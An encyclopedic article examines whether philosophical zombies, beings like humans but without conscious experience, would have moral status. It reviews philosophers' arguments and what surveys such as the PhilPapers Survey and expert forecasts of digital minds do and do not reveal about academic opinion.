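# Surveys of academics on whether philosophical zombies would have moral status

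## What a zombie is and what it means to matter morally

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that resembles a human as closely as possible but has no conscious experience. It talks, works, makes friends and complains of headaches, but there is nothing it is like to be it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* entry, G. F. Stout described a whole world of such beings in 1931, in which human bodies go on building bridges, writing books and arguing about materialism though nobody experiences anything. Stout thought common sense would find this incredible. In the 1970s Robert Kirk and others used zombies to argue against the view that everything is physical. Philosophers have since also used them in ethics to ask whether a being without experience could matter for its own sake, and surveys have put this question to academics.

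Zombies lack phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A being is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be that being. For example, there is something it is like to be a person smelling roasting coffee, but presumably nothing it is like to be a coffee pot. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the term to include the experience of seeing and hearing, feelings such as pleasure, pain and sorrow, and the experience of thinking and acting, all of which a zombie lacks.

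### How close to a human

Chalmers, who helped revive philosophical interest in zombies in the 1990s, distinguishes three ways a zombie could resemble a human. In the strictest, the zombie is an exact physical duplicate.

A looser version requires only a functional or behavioural duplicate. A behavioural duplicate does and says whatever a human would. A functional duplicate also has the same causal relations among sensory inputs, internal states and behaviour, though it may be made of different material. In a well-known example, a crowd of tiny people disable your brain and do its work, each replacing one neuron and passing on signals by phone, while the rest of your body carries on as before. Many people think it is at least an open question whether that system would feel anything.

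On the loosest version a zombie is just a non-conscious system that comes as close to an ordinary human as such a system can.

Arguments about the nature of mind need a zombie that is a physical duplicate of a person, because many philosophers who think consciousness is physical accept that a merely functional or behavioural copy might lack it. In ethics, the loosest version is enough, because the aim is to test whether the reasons for caring about a person remain when experience is removed and everything else is kept as fixed as possible. The version a survey describes can still affect how people answer.

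Philosophers disagree about how much of a mind a zombie has. On one influential account, wanting something means being in a state that combines with one's beliefs to produce behaviour that would bring it about. That account doesn't mention experience, so a zombie could want many things. Andreas Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, takes the mainstream position to be that a being with no capacity for consciousness can have beliefs and desires, while acknowledging that the question is controversial. If that position is wrong, a zombie only behaves as though it wanted things, and one of the main reasons for thinking that it might matter morally disappears.

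### Conceivable, possible, and what would follow

Physicalism is the view that everything about the mind, including consciousness, is physical. Dualism is the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical. Saul Kripke illustrated the disagreement by imagining that God has just created the entire physical universe, and asking whether God must do anything more for consciousness to exist. Physicalists say no, and dualists say yes. Strong illusionism is the view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist but only seems to. *Ethics without sentience* names the philosophers Frankish and Kammerer as proponents of this view, and distinguishes it from a milder position on which consciousness is real and material but differs from how it appears when people look inward.

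These positions bear on whether zombies are conceivable and whether they are possible, two questions that are easily confused. In the usual technical sense, something is conceivable if reasoning alone, without evidence about the world, cannot rule it out. Something is possible if things could have been that way, regardless of what anyone can rule out. This includes ways things could have been under different laws of nature, so even a dualist who thinks zombies are possible can accept that in this world a working human brain always comes with consciousness.

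The argument that made zombies famous is that zombies are conceivable, whatever is conceivable is possible, and therefore zombies are possible. If so, a world could be physically identical to ours but contain no experience, and physicalism is false. Some physicalists deny that zombies are conceivable. Many others accept that they are but deny that this makes them possible. They hold that pain, for example, is a certain physical state, so nothing could be in that state without being in pain, even though we could not have discovered this by reasoning alone. Similarly, people who knew no chemistry could coherently wonder whether water contained hydrogen, but since water is H2O, nothing without hydrogen could have been water.

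Whether zombies would matter morally is a separate question from whether they could exist. A physicalist who thinks physical duplicates without consciousness are impossible may still say that if one existed, it would be wrong to thwart its plans. Another physicalist may say that it would matter no more than a wax figure. Dualists can disagree in the same way.

Some people will be reluctant to judge the moral status of something they think is impossible. The loosest definition of a zombie helps with this. Functionalists, who hold that mental states are functional states, must deny that a functional duplicate of a human could lack consciousness, but they can accept that a system fairly similar to a human might have no experience. The question is odd for illusionists for a different reason, since they think ordinary humans have no phenomenal consciousness either.

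### Moral status

A being has moral status, also called "moral standing" or "moral patienthood", if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. On the standard view, humans and dogs have moral status and cups do not. Smashing a neighbour's cup may well be wrong, but it wrongs the neighbour, and there would be no reason to spare the cup if nobody owned or wanted it. There is a reason not to kick a stray dog even if nobody owns it or is fond of it, because of what the kick does to the dog. According to *Moral Status*, the difference is a matter of interests. Paintings and cars have none, so nothing can go well or badly for them.

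Full moral status means mattering as much, and in the same way, as an ordinary human. Partial moral status means mattering less. On the standard view, humans have full status and dogs have partial status. According to *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the core of full status is a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer. This presumption normally holds even when killing the being would save several others. Some philosophers add a strong reason to help such beings and to treat them fairly. A farmer dividing feed between cows and chickens, by contrast, need not worry about fairness. Kant and some other philosophers recognise only one level of protection. Among those who accept degrees, someone can say that a zombie would have moral status whether they think it matters as much as a human or only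 as much as a rabbit.

A good reason to treat something well does not always show that it has moral status, because the reason may be for someone else's sake. Kant argued that people should avoid cruelty to animals because the habit might lead them to mistreat humans. Likewise, someone might refuse to torture a zombie for fear of growing callous, or because the zombie's conscious friends would grieve. A stronger reason also does not always indicate higher moral status. It may be worse for a parent to kill their own child than a stranger's, but the two children have the same status.

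### Consciousness or agency

The consciousness requirement is the claim that only beings capable of phenomenal consciousness have moral status. Because it requires only the capacity, it does not exclude people in dreamless sleep. Chalmers defends the requirement, with some hesitation, and offers what he calls a speculative explanation of why it might be true. He suggests that knowledge, friendship and getting what one wants may have value beyond the experience of having them, but that things are meaningful, and so genuinely valuable, only to a conscious being. Nothing could then be good or bad for a being without consciousness.

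Chalmers also appeals to intuitions about cases. If a runaway trolley will hit either one conscious human or five zombies, many people, including Chalmers, would save the human, which suggests that zombies at least lack full moral status. People's answers vary when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of humanlike zombies. Saving the chicken suggests that zombies have no moral status, while saving the planet suggests either that they have partial status or that the chooser is being cautious. Chalmers points out that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken. His own intuition about the planet case is unclear, but he says that in practice he would kill the chicken.

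The requirement that a being be conscious is weaker than a more familiar claim, associated with Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, that it must be able to feel pleasure or suffering. Chalmers thinks this second claim is plainly false. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", loosely modelled on the characters in *Star Trek*, who consciously think, perceive and pursue goals such as advancing science but never feel good or bad, and he judges that killing one would be about as bad as killing a human. Writers use the word "sentience" both for consciousness in general and for the capacity to feel good or bad, so an academic who says that only sentient beings matter could hold either view, though both views exclude zombies.

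The agency view is the claim that desires, goals or agency can give a being moral status even without phenomenal consciousness. Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher, gave a short argument for it in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He argued that anything others can benefit or harm deserves some moral concern. On an influential theory of welfare, a being's life goes better when its desires are fulfilled and worse when they are not. Desires do not seem to need consciousness, at least not all the time. Mogensen, for example, still wants his wife to be happy when that desire is not part of his conscious experience. If a being with no consciousness at all could also have desires, others could benefit or harm it, and it would deserve some concern.

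The argument depends heavily on an inference from a desire that a conscious man is not currently thinking about to a desire in something that never experiences anything. Chalmers mentions the objection that only conscious beings can have desires, even unconscious ones, though he thinks this would require contestable assumptions about the mind. His own explanation of the requirement suggests a second objection, that a zombie can have desires but fulfilling them is not valuable to it in any full sense, because nothing means anything to it. Much of the disagreement between the two views depends on whether that second objection is right.

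Mogensen does not quite accept this argument. If wanting something only means acting so as to bring it about, then companies want things, and it is hard to believe that Samsung matters for its own sake. He therefore counts only desires that involve some positive emotion or similar state, and argues that emotions can occur without experience. A driver fighting to control a car may discover only afterwards, from fingernail marks in the steering wheel, how frightened they were. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, happy or angry faces shown too briefly for people to notice changed how much thirsty participants poured and drank, but not how they said they felt. Sceptics reply that the participants may have had feelings too slight or too short to report.

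The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines robots on a distant planet that make art, form friendships and raise families, though the best science shows that they have no experience. A scientist is about to cut open a small one when its mother begs for its life. Kagan has no doubt that it would be wrong to go on, and thinks the robots' agency alone explains why. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong, but because the robots have emotions, which companies lack. He gives the case only limited weight, since it is hard to picture desperate pleading while keeping in mind that nobody feels desperate.

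Versions of the agency view also differ in how much agency they require. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) distinguishes the capacity to pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions, the further capacity to endorse those states on reflection, and the capacity to assess them rationally. A humanlike zombie would have all three if it can have beliefs and desires at all. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini among the philosophers who deny the consciousness requirement. They argue from leading theories of welfare and of mental states that some AI systems may have well-being without consciousness. Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that their case against the requirement fails.

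Someone can reject the consciousness requirement without accepting the agency view. Some environmental thinkers hold that trees matter to some degree in their own right, though trees have neither experiences nor plans. Chalmers observes that if a tree can have partial moral status, presumably a zombie can too. He is sympathetic to the requirement, but allows that it would not be unreasonable to think a being could have partial, and perhaps even full, moral status without consciousness.

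## Surveys that put the question directly to academics

No published survey appears to have directly asked philosophers, consciousness researchers or other academics whether a being with humanlike desires and agency but no phenomenal consciousness could have moral status. There are therefore no percentages to report, and no evidence on whether specialists in consciousness or ethics would answer differently from their colleagues. Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik (2026) present answers to direct questions about consciousness and moral status in *Minds Matter*, but they were studying public opinion.

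Anyone who wants to know what academics think has to infer it from surveys on related questions and from philosophers' passing remarks about what they think most philosophers believe.

### Surveys of experts on neighbouring questions

Expert surveys in this area mostly concern whether machines could be conscious. The PhilPapers Survey, a large poll of professional philosophers, includes a question about future AI systems, and *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers the beliefs of AI researchers and the public. Answers to such questions don't reveal whether someone thinks zombies would have moral status. A person who is certain that no computer could feel anything might or might not think that a computer with plans and friendships would matter for its own sake.

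Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad (2025) ran the survey that came closest to the subject. In early 2025 they collected forecasts from 67 experts in digital minds research, AI research, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They defined a "digital mind" as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle. Respondents gave a 20% chance that they would exist by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100, and many expected the total welfare of digital minds to grow quickly after that.

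That definition excludes zombies. In the questionnaire for *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios* (2025), Caviola and Saad explained subjective experience with examples such as pleasure, pain, seeing and hearing, and said that people have it when awake or dreaming but not in dreamless sleep or under general anaesthesia. They asked respondents to keep to this notion because answers based on another could make the results ambiguous. In *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a transcript from PRISM, an organisation that studies the possibility of sentient machines, Caviola calls the definition somewhat narrow. He notes that other writers count any computer system with moral status as a digital mind, even a non-conscious one with robust agency or sophisticated, coherent preferences.

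The questions put to the 67 experts did not cover whether an AI system with stable goals would matter morally even if it felt nothing, so an expert who thought it would and one who regarded it as a mere tool could have given identical answers. The forecasts about welfare have a similar gap. If agency without feeling is enough for moral status, some of the AI systems that Caviola and Saad asked respondents to ignore matter morally, and the total could be larger than the forecasts suggest.

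Caviola and Saad used a narrow definition that left these systems out to keep two questions separate, not because they regard the matter as settled. In *Artificial Persons*, Saad and his co-author Bradley find it plausible that AI systems could have moral status without being capable of consciousness. Even with a broader definition, the 67 experts would be an odd group for estimating academic opinion. Some were forecasters or AI researchers, and people who work on digital minds probably chose the subject partly because they think such minds could matter.

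elDiarioAR's *¿Podría la IA tener conciencia?* is a Spanish version of a Guardian article by Caviola and the philosopher William MacAskill. They write that most experts think AI consciousness is possible in principle, according to surveys that they and other researchers have done. They don't name the surveys, though the one by Caviola and Saad is probably among them. In the next paragraph they say that AI systems might have moral status even if they are not conscious, because some could have sophisticated long-term preferences and a kind of identity over time, or could form relationships with humans. They cite no survey for this, so the expert opinion they report is about consciousness rather than moral status.

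They also suggest that AI systems might deserve care just for their complexity, as a cathedral or a coral reef might. This isn't obviously a reason to think the systems have moral status, since a cathedral has no interests. If a survey asked academics only whether a non-conscious AI system would deserve respect or care, some would say yes because they thought it mattered as a person does, and others because they thought it mattered as a cathedral does.

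Digital Minds Newsletter's *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, a June 2026 round-up of the field that Caviola and Saad help to write, describes further surveys of academics and experts, again on other questions. In one, Hamid Moradi and colleagues surveyed 553 academics from different disciplines about large language models, and roughly half thought that today's models are conscious to some extent. Respondents' belief systems and conceptual frameworks predicted their answers far better than their technical knowledge did. If the same is true of opinions about zombies, specialists would differ from other academics mainly because they hold different theories of the mind or of ethics, and knowing more about AI would make little difference, though nobody seems to have tested this.

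The round-up also includes an argument by the philosopher Patrick Butlin that the average expert estimate of the probability that some AI system is already conscious, around 4.5%, is about right. This can be consistent with Moradi's result, because Moradi counted people who attribute some degree of consciousness to language models, whereas an average probability reflects how confident people are. But the two figures, seen separately, give very different pictures of expert opinion. Surveys on zombies could cause the same confusion if one research team counted respondents who thought moral status possible and another averaged how likely respondents thought it was.

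Alexander Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts which AI risks should take priority, including the treatment of potentially sentient AI. That risk received low ratings, and Saeri's team left it out of the main rankings because their framework counted only harm to humans. They caution that the low ratings reflect that restriction and do not show that experts think the risk is unimportant.

### The AI Consciousness and Moral Status survey

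In July 2024, Luong (2024) announced the AI Consciousness and Moral Status survey, a ten-minute questionnaire, in *AI consciousness & moral status* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The survey was inspired by the PhilPapers Survey and covered consciousness and sentience, moral status and moral agency, and the risks that conscious AI might suffer or might endanger humanity, for example by competing for resources.

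The announcement lists these topics but not the questions, so it doesn't show whether any question described a being with agency but no experience. It also groups moral status with moral agency, which is the ability to act rightly or wrongly and be responsible for it. A baby, for example, has moral status but not moral agency. Someone could answer questions about both without saying whether a being that isn't conscious could have moral status.

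Luong's team wanted to give policymakers, journalists and the public a general picture of what experts believe, including where they disagree or are unsure. The team also wanted to help the experts themselves, who might be wrong about what most other experts believe. It hoped to compare the views of people in industry, academia and policy, and to repeat the survey every year to see whether opinions change as the technology does.

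Anyone with the link could take part. On the project's page, *AI Consciousness & Moral Status Survey*, the team asked readers to distribute the questionnaire widely to help them collect a large and diverse sample. They supplied a message to post on social media and invited readers to share a post about the survey from the philosopher Tim Crane's account.

Open recruitment is cheap and can bring in people a researcher would never have thought to invite. But nobody can know how many people saw the survey link and ignored it, so researchers cannot calculate a response rate. Respondents are people who happen to follow the right forum or account and care enough about the subject to spend ten minutes on it. This is selection bias, and even a thousand responses collected in the same way would not have removed it.

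Another objection came from a forum member who commented on the post *AI consciousness and moral status* that they had voted it down for "lack of credibility". They wrote that the survey asked busy people for their time and information without showing a track record or any vetting, or explaining how the team would use the answers. The organiser replied that they were a co-author of a position paper, which they had been sending to well-established reviewers in the field, and pointed to a description of the survey's aims.

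The objection is partly about manners, but it also raises a concern about the data. The survey was intended to show where experts stand. If established philosophers and scientists reacted as this reader did, they would have ignored it, and the answers would have come disproportionately from students, enthusiasts and people who already knew the organisers.

No results seem to have appeared. Any results could show that some academics hold each view, and perhaps how strongly, but not what share of philosophers or of consciousness researchers hold it.

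### What philosophers say that most philosophers think

Several authors have nonetheless described the balance of opinion. Shepherd writes in *Non-human moral status* that the view that moral status requires consciousness "seems to enjoy a significant majority" among philosophers and bioethicists. Shepherd (2024) writes in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* that few think consciousness is unnecessary for moral significance. Levy (2024) begins *Consciousness Ain't All That* by claiming that most philosophers think phenomenal consciousness underlies moral considerability (another term for moral status), "or at any rate makes a large contribution" to it.

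Levy's claim is much weaker than Shepherd's. A philosopher might think that a zombie would matter a little, but that an ordinary human matters far more because the human has experiences. She would belong to Levy's majority, since she thinks consciousness contributes a lot to moral status, but not to Shepherd's, since she doesn't think consciousness is necessary for it. If most philosophers agreed with her, Levy would be right and Shepherd would be wrong, so Levy's remark doesn't support Shepherd's.

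According to the abstract of *Consciousness and emotions in non-human animals*, a study that compares laypeople with experts, scientists, philosophers and laypeople all regard consciousness and the ability to feel emotions as "key determinants" of moral status. This claim is similar to Levy's. But a key determinant need not be a requirement, so the claim leaves open whether a being without consciousness could have moral status.

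Shepherd's definition of the consciousness-based approach, which follows the philosopher Henry Shevlin, also allows for moral status without consciousness. It covers only psychological moral status, meaning the moral status a being has because of its mental life. A supporter could still think that a non-conscious thing matters for some other reason, such as its place in an ecosystem. If that supporter read the question strictly, they would have to answer that moral status without consciousness is possible, though not for the reasons the agency view gives.

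Shepherd cites six published works, one of them his own, as evidence that the approach is widespread. Levy discusses the arguments of a few philosophers who have written about the value of consciousness. Their impressions have some value, because philosophers who work on moral status have read and heard many colleagues on the subject and are more likely than people outside the field to know which view is orthodox. But the colleagues Shepherd knows in this way are mostly people who write about consciousness and ethics. He has no comparable way to know what philosophers of science, logicians and historians of philosophy think, or how many people in his own field have never made up their minds.

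Shepherd and Levy are both sympathetic to the minority view, which gives some reason to believe them when they say the other side is larger. But a paper that challenges an orthodoxy is more interesting if the orthodoxy exists, so they may also have an incentive to overstate how widely the majority view is held.

Levy gives a more specific reason for caution when he discusses Charles Siewert, Uriah Kriegel and Diane O'Leary, who all give consciousness a central place in ethics. On his reading, they claim that a being must be conscious to have a special protection against being sacrificed to produce more good overall, but not that it must be conscious to matter morally at all. Siewert and O'Leary argue that each person's stream of experience is irreplaceable and belongs to that person alone, so one person can't make up for the loss of another. On this view, trees and bacteria might matter too,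 but people may trade their welfare off against that of others.

If Levy is right about them, these philosophers could consistently say that a zombie has partial moral status. They would then answer yes if asked only whether a being without consciousness could have moral status. So would Kagan, who thinks it would be wrong to cut open his non-conscious robots. They would disagree with him only if asked whether the being could have full moral status. Someone sorting philosophers by the general argument of their papers would probably have put all three on Chalmers's side.

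### Why counting papers is not counting opinions

There is no survey to consult, and counting publications can't replace one, but the literature does show that both views have serious defenders. Chalmers and Declan Smithies defend the view that moral status requires consciousness, while Kagan, Levy, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject or doubt it. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, a forthcoming volume, *The Importance of Being Conscious*, includes a chapter by Chalmers arguing that consciousness grounds moral status and a chapter by David Papineau arguing that it does not. Papineau thinks the concept of consciousness is too loose to determine which nonhuman creatures matter morally.

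One chapter on each side does not suggest that philosophers are evenly split, because editors look for contributors who disagree. Journals also have little use for a paper that only endorses the usual view. A philosopher who finds it obvious that zombies don't matter may never write about them, while one who has thought of a new reason to doubt it has something to publish. This would make the agency view look more popular than it is. There is also a bias in the other direction. Authors who write about animals, patients with brain injuries or AI often take the importance of consciousness for granted and go straight to asking who is conscious. Someone who counted these papers would be counting an assumption that their authors may never have examined.

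It is also hard to work out how an author would answer. *Artificial Persons* discusses a series of works that look beyond consciousness, some of which fit the zombie question fairly well. Ladak concludes that AI systems with sufficiently complex preferences and goals may have moral standing whether or not they are conscious, so he would presumably allow that a humanlike zombie could too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that well-being is possible without consciousness, and well-being brings moral status if, as is widely assumed, a being whose life can go well or badly matters to some extent.

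Other works in the series would be harder to classify. Semler argues that a being without phenomenal consciousness could have the core capacities of a moral agent, but this doesn't settle whether anyone could wrong it. Keeling and Street survey possible grounds for the welfare of AI systems, including agency and relationships, without necessarily endorsing them. Gunkel denies that moral status depends on a being's properties, such as sentience, and treats it instead as a way of responding to others and taking responsibility for them. He might well refuse to choose between consciousness and agency. The survey would need an option for respondents who reject the question, and a count of papers would have to assign him to one of the two camps.

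Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer's view raises a different problem. As Shepherd explains, they think an AI system that can't feel pain has no right not to be caused pain, but might still have a right to freedom, because it could use information to make choices and pursue goals. Such a system would have some of the rights that humans have but not others. A survey with the options "full", "partial" and "none" would presumably record this as partial moral status, grouping them with people who think a zombie has every right a human has, only weaker.

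Faden and colleagues hold that sentience is both necessary and sufficient for animals to have some level of moral status, and that more sophisticated thought can raise that level, but they withhold judgement about AI. Shepherd sees little reason to treat animals and AI differently, but Faden and colleagues do, so their work on animals doesn't show what they would say about a zombie.

Shepherd divides the possible positions into six families, three of which treat consciousness as necessary for moral status. Supporters of these three disagree about whether consciousness is sufficient, and about whether anything else, such as intelligence or relationships, can raise a conscious being's status. They would all say that a zombie has no moral status, at least on psychological grounds.

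On the remaining three views, consciousness is not necessary for moral status. The first is that consciousness is irrelevant, in which case a humanlike zombie presumably matters exactly as much as a human. The second is that consciousness is sufficient, but so is something else, such as having desires. According to Shepherd, this is the most popular view among those who deny that consciousness is necessary. The third is that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient but adds to the status of a being that has it. Shepherd knows of nobody who has argued for this in print.

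Many people may think that consciousness is one of several things that contribute to how much a being matters, and that none of them is decisive. The view isn't unusual, but a philosopher who held it vaguely would have little reason to write a paper about it. A lack of papers therefore wouldn't show that nobody believes it. An anonymous survey could find people whom a literature search can't.

Published positions also go out of date. Levy notes in a footnote that Shepherd, who wrote a book on the value of consciousness, has since become more sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is not necessary for moral status, though he has no settled view. Shepherd cites six works to show how widespread the consciousness-based approach is, and one of them is his own earlier work. A count of published positions could therefore record him on both sides, or only on the side the counter happened to read.

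Even a recent paper may not reveal what its author believes. Levy argues that we ought to take very seriously the view that moral status depends on functional properties, meaning what a mind does rather than how it feels. He says that consciousness may be sufficient for moral value but may not be necessary. Shepherd wants to show that the case for requiring consciousness is too weak to guide policy, but someone could accept that and still think the requirement more likely true than false. Chalmers supports the requirement but would not call its opponents unreasonable. The natural way to record opinions like these is to let people say that they lean towards a view, as the PhilPapers Survey does, or to ask them for a probability.

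### What a majority would be evidence of

If a well-run survey did find that most philosophers accept the consciousness requirement, how much this should count would depend on how they arrived at it. Shepherd notes that some people accept the requirement because of an argument or because it makes for a simpler theory, while others have a strong intuition. The intuition often comes from imagining a mind like one's own and then removing the experience, which leaves a stream of information processing that is "all dark inside".

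Shepherd thinks this exercise is unreliable. People know that pain or satisfaction matters because they can notice it in themselves, but they can notice only what is conscious. If they looked inward and then imagined their consciousness gone, they would find nothing valuable left, even if a zombie's mental life did contain something that mattered.

An obvious reply is that people do know something about unconscious mental states, because they have them, and an unconscious desire that is never satisfied doesn't seem to bother them. Shepherd answers with Peter Carruthers's suggestion that conscious people identify only with their conscious desires. Their unconscious desires seem not quite to belong to them, so they could easily be wrong to think that frustrating those desires does them no harm. This shows at most that the intuition could be mistaken, not that unfulfilled unconscious desires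 are bad for anyone.

If Shepherd is right, a large majority among philosophers would be weak evidence for the requirement, because people who make the same error in imagination would all give the same answer. A survey could investigate this by asking respondents why they answered as they did. The majority would be stronger evidence if most of those who accepted the requirement could point to an argument than if they simply found the zombie's life empty.

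Shepherd also describes a pair of cases that would work well in a questionnaire. In the first, people want to clear a field for a mediocre music festival, which would mean exterminating a non-conscious creature about as simple as a snail. In the second, the creature is also non-conscious, but it raises its young, has relationships, makes long-term plans and achieves things. Anyone who thinks moral status requires consciousness has to say that neither creature deserves protection for its own sake. Shepherd leans towards protecting the sophisticated one.

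Neither creature is conscious, so if respondents accept the description, a difference between their two answers could not be due to disagreement about whether one of the creatures secretly feels something. Kagan's robots lack this control, since readers have no simpler, equally unconscious creature to compare with the mother begging for her child's life. A respondent who protected the sophisticated creature but not the snail-like one would express something close to the agency view, whatever they said when asked about the requirement in the abstract.

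Other thought experiments would be less useful because they are about something else. Siewert imagined a person losing all phenomenal consciousness while the rest of their mind keeps working, and Kriegel turned this into an offer from God. If you accept, you will achieve everything you want, but you will never experience anything again. Kriegel finds the offer so unattractive that he would be indifferent between accepting it and being destroyed and replaced by a duplicate.

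A survey that put Kriegel's offer to academics would show whether they think a life without experience is worth having for the person who lives it, but not whether they think the resulting zombie has moral status. Someone might flatly refuse the offer and still think it wrong to kill a person who had accepted it. Many philosophers would connect the two questions because they think a being matters only if its life can go well or badly for it, but this is an additional premise, and respondents would differ over it.

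Levy compares the offer of a successful life without experience with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user a lifetime of wonderful but illusory experiences. He writes that most philosophers are about as reluctant to enter the machine as they would be to lose their consciousness. The PhilPapers Survey has asked philosophers whether they would enter the machine, so that half of the comparison can be checked. There seems to be no corresponding figure for the offer.

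Levy is not sure that he shares Kriegel's reaction. Apart from pain, his experiences do not seem to him especially intense or rich, and he doesn't think a John Coltrane solo is uplifting because of its felt quality. He wonders whether only people with livelier inner lives than his find the prospect of losing them so dreadful. If he is right, philosophers with vivid experiences may be more likely both to accept the consciousness requirement and to build careers writing about consciousness. The intuition behind the requirement would then appear more common in the literature than it is among academics, and a survey could detect this only by including people who have never written on the subject.

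## What the large surveys of philosophers and scientists imply

The second PhilPapers Survey included many philosophers who have never written about consciousness. David Bourget and David Chalmers, who defends the consciousness requirement, ran it in October and November 2020 and asked professional philosophers up to 100 questions. The questions covered zombies, consciousness, well-being and the experience machine, but not the moral status of beings without consciousness. The results show how many philosophers hold views that bear on whether zombies matter, but it takes further argument to get from those views to an answer.

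### Respondents and percentages

Bourget and Chalmers drew up a list of 7,685 philosophers to survey. For Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, it covered the regular faculty of every philosophy department that offered a bachelor's degree and had at least four members. For other countries, it covered philosophers in similar departments who had published in English. They emailed everyone on the list an invitation and up to two reminders, and 1,785 people (23%) completed the survey. Using a list is much better than sharing a link, because it shows how many people didn't respond and, to some extent, what kind of philosophers they were.

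Each respondent answered 40 main questions, including those on zombies, physicalism and the experience machine. They also answered at least ten randomly assigned questions from a pool of 60 more specialised ones, which included questions on consciousness and well-being. Answering the rest of the pool was optional, so those questions have fewer answers, though 925 people answered all 100 questions. The published totals also leave out people who skipped a question or said they were not familiar enough with the issue.

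Respondents could accept or lean towards an answer, and they could endorse several at once. For example, someone might think that a life goes well partly because of how it feels and partly because the person gets what they want. *Survey Results*, a page on PhilPeople, therefore gives two percentages for most answers. PhilPeople is the online directory of philosophers that Bourget and Chalmers used for the survey. The inclusive figure covers everyone who accepted or leaned towards the answer, whatever else they endorsed. The exclusive figure, in brackets below, covers only people who endorsed that answer alone. People who combined answers also appear under "other", along with agnostics and people who wrote in an alternative, so the inclusive figures and "other" can add up to more than 100%.

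| Question | Accept or lean towards | Other | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zombies | inconceivable 16.40% (15.84%); conceivable but not metaphysically possible 36.52% (35.78%); metaphysically possible 24.41% (24.22%) | 24.16% | 1,610 |
| Mind | physicalism 51.93% (51.59%); non-physicalism 32.08% (31.85%) | 16.56% | 1,733 |
| Consciousness | dualism 21.96% (20.00%); eliminativism 4.51% (3.82%); functionalism 33.04% (29.51%); identity theory 13.33% (11.47%); panpsychism 7.55% (6.08%) | 29.12% | 1,020 |
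| Well-being | hedonism/experientialism 12.72% (10.13%); desire satisfaction 18.61% (15.10%); objective list 53.15% (49.95%) | 24.82% | 967 |
| Experience machine (would you enter?) | yes 13.34% (13.34%); no 76.86% (76.86%) | 9.81% | 1,642 |

### From the mind to morals

Just over half of the respondents chose an answer implying that zombies could not exist. About a quarter thought zombies were metaphysically possible, meaning that they could exist, perhaps under different laws of nature. These answers do not show how either group thinks a zombie should be treated.

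The figures don't show how many philosophers would balk at a moral question about zombies, because Bourget and Chalmers did not define the word, and most philosophers would take it to mean an exact physical duplicate. Someone who finds such a zombie inconceivable may easily imagine a humanlike robot that feels nothing.

The answers on consciousness show which kinds of zombie a respondent could think possible. The third of respondents who favour functionalism must rule out both functional and physical duplicates without experience. Identity theorists hold that conscious states are brain states, so they must rule out physical duplicates without experience, but they can allow a functional duplicate without it if the duplicate is made of something other than neurons. Panpsychists think that consciousness exists throughout nature, even in particles, though they can still deny that every collection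 of particles has its own experience. Eliminativism, the view that consciousness does not exist, is the option closest to strong illusionism, but only 46 people chose it, too few to reveal much about what illusionists think on other questions.

Physicalism is the majority view, but it has no moral consequences by itself.

The question about the experience machine looks more promising because it concerns what people value. Levy was right that most philosophers are reluctant to enter the machine. 77% would stay out and 13% would go in. Refusing suggests that someone cares about more than how life feels, for example about having real friends. If real friendship can be good for a person beyond the feelings it brings, perhaps it could be good for a zombie too.

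That last step is weak. The person deciding whether to enter the machine will be conscious either way, and can value real friendship while thinking it would be worth nothing to a being that never feels anything, which is roughly how Chalmers explains the consciousness requirement. The question was also about what respondents would do, and a parent might stay out for their children's sake while believing that life in the machine would be better for the parent.

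Theories of well-being are more directly relevant. Experientialists, of whom hedonists are the best known, hold that only experiences make a life go better or worse for the one living it. On this view nothing can be good or bad for a zombie, so zombies have no moral status if only beings with interests do. Only 13% of respondents chose experientialism, and about a fifth of those also endorsed another theory.

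On the remaining theories, a zombie's life could in principle go well. Desire theorists think that people benefit from getting what they want, and a zombie might want things. Objective list theorists think that things such as knowledge and achievement are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and a zombie scientist might have both. But a philosopher who accepts one of these theories for humans doesn't have to apply it to zombies, and nobody asked respondents whether they did.

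A zombie can benefit from getting what it wants only if it can have desires. Bourget and Chalmers asked about "propositional attitudes", the technical term for states such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. According to PhilPeople, 46% of the 794 respondents thought these states are representational, and 31% thought they are dispositions, roughly tendencies to act and react in certain ways. Only 7% chose the phenomenal view, which ties such states to experience. This gives some support to Mogensen's impression that the mainstream position allows beliefs and desires without consciousness.

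The support is limited because someone who chose "representational" may think that only a conscious being can represent anything. On a separate question, 13% of 717 respondents traced intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about things, to experience. In the Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese writes perfect replies in Chinese by following a rule book. Of 1,031 respondents, 67% thought there was no understanding in the room. Philosophers who think the right behaviour doesn't guarantee understanding may also doubt that a zombie that talks about its plans really has plans.

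### Why the totals cannot be combined

Many philosophers accept a theory of well-being that leaves room for zombies, and many accept a theory of desire that does the same. We can't infer from this that many accept the agency view, because the totals don't show whether the same people hold both theories.

If a share A of a group holds one view and a share B holds another, the share that holds both is between max(0, A + B − 1) and min(A, B). It is highest when everyone who holds the rarer view also holds the more common one, and lowest when as few people as possible hold both. Some overlap is unavoidable only when A and B add up to more than 100%.

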